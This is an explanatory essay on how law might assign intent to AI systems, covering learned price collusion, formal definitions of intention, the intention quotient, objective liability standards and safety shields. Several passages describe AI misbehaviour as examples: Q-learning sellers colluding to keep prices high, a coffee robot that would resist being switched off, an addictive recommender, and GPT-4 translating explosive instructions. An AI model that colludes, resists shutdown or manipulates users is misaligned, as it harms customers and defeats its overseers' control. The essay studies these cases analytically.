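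Kneer found that laypeople readily describe algorithms as deceiving. That could matter in countries with juries, where the legal meaning of intent partly follows the everyday one.

A defence lawyer might compare a reactive policy to a sleepwalker. Courts have acquitted people who did something in their sleep because they were not aware of acting. Ashton and Franklin raise this comparison but think fast, unreflective thinking is closer to provocation, in which someone briefly loses control. Provocation only makes an offence less serious, and only in limited circumstances.

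Legislators still write purposes into rules about AI. The 2021 draft of Article 5 of the EU AI Act would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way. A company could have argued that its recommender aimed only at engagement and that any distortion was a side effect. The final Act, from 2024, bans such techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. The ban applies if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An introductory recital adds that the provider need not have intended the harm.

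The final text therefore covers effects that nobody intended. Purpose still matters for techniques that are not subliminal, which the text covers only if they are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". If a policy found such a technique by trial and error, someone still has to decide whose purpose counts.

### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

Simple model-free agents can also learn to behave like members of a cartel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The main experiment had two sellers with the same constant costs. In each period, each seller chose one of 15 prices, and its Q-table had a row for every pair of prices the two could have charged in the previous period. As a seller raised its price, it gradually lost customers, some of whom switched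 to its rival while others bought nothing. The reward was profit, and the programs could not communicate.

The researchers measured the result by

profit gain = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the sellers' average profit. π_N is their profit under ordinary competition, when neither could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. π_M is their profit if one owner set both prices. A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The sellers typically ended between about 0.7 and 0.9.

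High prices alone do not show that the sellers had a strategy, so the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. They then let both programs follow their tables again. The other seller cut its price too, and the two gradually returned to the high price. The seller that cut first usually lost more during this response than it had gained from its cut.

Two tables can sustain a high price in this way although neither contains anything like a threat. In a simplified market, suppose each seller charges either a high or a low price. Each earns 3 per period if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one seller charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Both have learned to charge the low price if their last two prices differed, and the high price otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. A cut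 earns 4 now, 1 in the next period, when both prices are low, and 3 in every period after that:

4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2

Each seller's table therefore ranks the high price above the low one, and neither undercuts the other.

Several economists doubt that real firms need to worry about this. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The journal version argues that Q-learning can learn collusive strategies only over periods too long to matter to a firm. If learning takes 500,000 periods, a seller that changes its price every hour needs 57 years. The journal version also objects that the competitors in these experiments are committed to the same algorithm from the same starting point.

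*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) attributes the high prices to too little exploration. Suppose a seller in the simplified market last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, and so learned that the low price was worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Both sellers later settled on the high price, worth 30. If the rival would keep its price high whatever happened, undercutting it would now be worth 40. The seller doesn't undercut because it has stopped trying the low price and never corrects its estimate of 10, not because a threat deters it. Abada and colleagues found that programs competed harder when they explored more thoroughly, and that some more sophisticated programs could exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

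The strategies Q-learners learn also depend on the design of the market. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where sellers take turns setting prices, Q-learners settled on collusive strategies when they had few prices to choose from. With more options, their prices increasingly moved in cycles but stayed above the competitive level.

The rival's response to the forced price cut is evidence that the sellers had not simply got stuck, since a stuck seller would have had no particular reason to respond. But the cut also puts the rival in a situation it rarely met late in training, so its response might come from old, unreliable values. A stricter test is to freeze one seller's table and calculate the other seller's most profitable reply. If that reply is the high price, the threat of punishment does make undercutting unprofitable. If undercutting would earn more, the other seller has failed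 to learn that.

Researchers could then let the programs explore for longer, start them at different times and pair them with other algorithms. If high prices still emerged, and did so within a time a firm would accept, we would have much more reason to expect them in real markets.

Customers pay too much under either explanation, but cartel law may not help them because it generally requires some form of coordination between firms, and these programs learned without any. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) asks whether this leaves a gap in the law and whether legislators should extend the ban on cartels to fill it.

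Recent American rules mostly deal with software that connects competitors. Since January 2026, California has prohibited firms from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. A 2025 New York law prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates prices using data from several landlords. Both laws depend on what people agreed, did or knew, so nobody has to decide what an algorithm intended. But two firms that independently trained their own Q-learners would probably not break either law.

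### Was the outcome the point of the action?

For laws that do depend on intent, several researchers have tried to define it precisely enough to calculate. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that a person takes an action in order to affect an outcome if they would not have taken it had it made no difference to that outcome.

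In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) apply a similar test to Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money adds 10 to his utility and lighting the fire subtracts 1. Burning the garage then gives him 9, and doing nothing gives him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would give him 10, so he would leave the garage alone. He therefore intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, doing nothing would still give him 0, so he would still light the fire. Destroying the car is therefore a side effect, even if he knows it will happen.

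The test also counts the means to an end as intended. To fetch coffee, a robot may have to get beans, work the espresso machine and stay switched on by resisting anyone who tries to turn it off. If any of these were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step, so it intends each of them, including staying on, although its designers asked only for coffee.

Testing for intent by guaranteeing one outcome at a time can give the wrong answer when someone has two reasons to act, either of which would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so he would seem to intend neither death. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if all were guaranteed.

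The result also depends on what else the person could have done. A man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative was no job. If the alternative was another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on how the model divides up events. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, she intends only the collision, because that is what stops the trolley. If the model treats them as one event, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. In court, the defence would presumably prefer to treat the two events separately, and a judge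 would have to settle the question before anyone could calculate intent.

Ward and colleagues also found that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition goes wrong when luck can produce the outcome. A recommender shows a user addictive videos to keep her watching. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward, although it cannot affect when she sleeps. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends her to watch only when she is asleep, because that is the best outcome. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice affected it.

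These definitions refer to what the agent believes and values, which nobody can simply read from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed. By this test, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did not run to the end of the level in order to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get it. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always responds optimally to changes and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

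They also tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, an early model from OpenAI. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get him to call for help.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By this test, it had translated the instructions in order to teach him how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A sentence meant to change one fact can change how a model understands the whole request. Newer models are no easier to test in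 this respect, since Smith and colleagues found that small changes in wording could change what Gemini seemed to believe about itself.

A frozen Q-table causes the opposite problem. The table no longer changes, so guaranteeing the outcome won't affect the agent's actions unless it affects what the agent observes. Otherwise, the test will detect no intention, however harmful the policy is. An investigator could instead retrain the agent with the outcome guaranteed and see whether it still learns the harmful action. This would show what training was selecting for, which may be what a regulator most needs to know.

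### Assessing a policy after an accident

If investigators have the policy and a good model of its surroundings, they can ask how close it came to making a harmful event as likely as possible. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure this by

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

where P is the probability of the event if the agent follows its policy from a given state. P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a comparison group could achieve. The difference between them is the "scope of agency", or how much the agent's choices could affect the event.

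Suppose a car could make the probability of hitting a pedestrian anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and its policy makes it 0.8. The quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.88, which is suspicious because the car could have made a collision much less likely. On sheet ice, the possible range might be only 0.75 to 0.85. A policy that made the probability 0.84 would then have a quotient of 0.9, even though the car could have done little to prevent the collision.

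The paper's case study is a simulated collision on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the car's view of a pedestrian. The researchers averaged the quotient over the moments before the collision, giving more weight to moments when the car had more influence. They excluded from the comparison group any policy that stops the car when no pedestrian is near. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 for evidence of intent, or at most 0.25 for evidence against it, and a scope of agency of at least 0.5 for either. The car had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion.

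They then varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. When they compared this policy with two others, the three quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. The evidence on the policy with a quotient of 0.53 was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

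This method works equally well for a lookup table and a planner, because it depends only on what the policy does. But it doesn't separate aims from side effects. Bob's fire made the destruction of Alice's car as likely as it could be, so his quotient for the car would be 1. An expert could add a scenario in which the car was parked elsewhere and Bob still burned the garage, but the paper's automatic procedures keep only scenarios that end in the event. Similarly, a policy that drives fast only to save time may get a high quotient for collisions.

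Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that the evidence must remain incomplete because they cannot see the agent's beliefs. They also need an accurate model of the environment and, for a neural network, a way to translate the network into a policy that their software can check. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the quotient the same way and repeats that it means little where the agent has little influence.

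### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do, so they want courts to treat AI as they already treat corporations. A corporation has no single mind, so courts either ascribe an intention to it or hold it to a standard of conduct. For AI, Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and would require the people who design and use it to reduce its risks to a reasonable level.

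Under this proposal, the responsible party is always a person or an organisation. A company should not owe its customers less care because it has replaced an employee with a program. If the employee had a duty to put clients' interests first, as some financial advisers do, the company must meet the same standard when a program does the job.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the main reasons for considering what people actually thought do not apply to machines, which have no fear of lawsuits and no liberty to protect. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, because people might otherwise keep quiet about important matters for fear of being sued.

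Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its developers had taken reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings, as a court does with a defective product, rather than whether the model knew the list was false. A person who publishes the list has intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies to him. If he wrote the prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, he acted with malice.

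Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame suits this proposal better than their definition of intention does. It depends on how much an action raised the probability of a harm compared with an alternative, and it is lower if the alternative was burdensome. Suppose someone is certain to die unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would cut the risk to 0.2. If pulling it is no burden, the bystander's degree of blame for doing nothing is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The probabilities can differ from the ones the person being blamed had in mind. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings may believe it is safe, but one can calculate his blame from what he should have known. The same calculation could apply to a company that did not test its learned policy.

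Objective standards still require evidence about how policies learn. For example, whether a firm should have foreseen that its pricing program would keep prices high depends partly on whether Calvano and colleagues or their critics are right about real markets.

A presumption that programs intend whatever is foreseeable would also be too broad for some laws. Suppose two sellers in separate markets, one efficient and one not, each cut their price and foreseeably force a rival out. In the month of the cut, each would have earned 3 at the old price. Instead, the efficient seller earns 4 and the inefficient seller loses 1. In the next month, each earns 10 with the rival gone and would have earned 3 if it had stayed. The efficient seller would therefore gain from the cut even if the rival stayed, while the inefficient seller gains only because the rival leaves. The presumption would treat both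 as intending to force the rival out.

| | Cuts the price, and the rival leaves | Keeps the price, and the rival leaves anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient seller | −1 + 10 = 9 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Efficient seller | 4 + 10 = 14 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

The inefficient seller would have kept its old price if the rival had been going to leave anyway, so it cut the price to drive the rival out. The efficient seller would have cut its price either way, so the rival's departure was a side effect of ordinary competition. The presumption would treat both sellers alike because both could foresee that departure.

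Ayres and Balkin could reply that a rule against selling at a loss would catch the inefficient seller without anyone considering its intentions. This is a good reply where such a rule exists. An equally simple substitute for the intent to deceive is harder to think of, since honest and dishonest statements can use the same words.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to keep intent. They propose a set of factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and support this with experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and developed new strategies. They do not want to make AI systems legal persons, and think that attributing agency to them can serve the practical purposes people expect legal personhood to serve. Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs where the law needs them. The main difference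 is that Gervais and Nay would consider how the particular system behaves, while Ayres and Balkin would presume the intention from what was foreseeable.

### Blocking the action

Engineers can't tell a simple model-free agent not to intend something, but they can stop it from taking certain actions. Ashton and Franklin describe a shield, which sits between the agent and its environment and prevents the agent from choosing some actions in some states. The shield often uses a model of the world to predict an action's possible consequences, even if the agent cannot. They compare the agent and shield to Kahneman's two systems, with the shield as the slower, more analytical one.

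Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a corner, and its designers want the risk of a collision to stay below 5%. The shield's model estimates the lowest risk the robot could still achieve after each action. This is 12% if it accelerates, 4% if it coasts and 1% if it brakes. The shield rules out accelerating and lets the policy choose between the other two. The lowest achievable risk is the same kind of quantity as P_min in the intention quotient, but here the engineer uses it before an accident instead of after one.

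With a shield in place during training, the agent tries only permitted actions and learns a policy that works within those limits. Designers can keep the shield after training for situations the agent has not met. The shield works the same way whether the robot would have accelerated to save time, to hit someone or out of a learned bad habit.

A shield can fail if its model is wrong, for instance if the brakes are worse than the designers thought. The designers must also be able to specify the forbidden behaviour in terms of states and actions. They could easily prevent a pricing program from charging more than a fixed maximum. To prevent collusion, they might forbid it to lower its price after a rival does, but honest sellers do that too. A rule against lying is even harder to specify, because the shield would need to detect which statements are false and predict what the listener will take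 them to mean.

### What each approach can enforce

The approaches require different evidence, and each fails in different cases.

| Approach | What people need to know | What they can enforce | What they may miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable definitions of intent | An agreed causal model, and either the agent's beliefs and values or how it adapts | Laws against acting for a certain purpose | Harmful habits that do not adapt |
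| Intention quotient | The policy and an accurate model of its surroundings | Investigations after an accident, and comparisons between designs | The difference between an aim and a side effect |
| Objective standards | What the people responsible did and should have foreseen | Duties of care, and compensation | Harm that nobody could have foreseen, and wrongs that depend on purpose |
| Shields | A model of the environment and an exact limit on behaviour | Limits on actions before any harm occurs | Deception, collusion and anything the model leaves out |

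Shields and objective standards are mostly enough for a delivery robot that might run someone over. The robot's goals matter little to the victim and don't change the company's duty to test it. Defining intent is difficult, and worth doing mainly where lawful and unlawful conduct look alike from outside, as with the two price cuts.

In a predatory pricing case, the most useful finding may concern the people who trained the policy. If a firm rewarded its pricing program for a rival's departure, the reward function is direct evidence of the firm's own purpose, and investigators don't need to settle whether the program had one. If the reward was only profit, they would have to retrain the program in a simulated market where the rival leaves anyway, and see whether it still learned to sell at a loss. Neither check is possible unless the firm has kept its reward function, training environment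 and trained policy, so a duty to preserve these records would be useful whatever view a court takes of machine intent.
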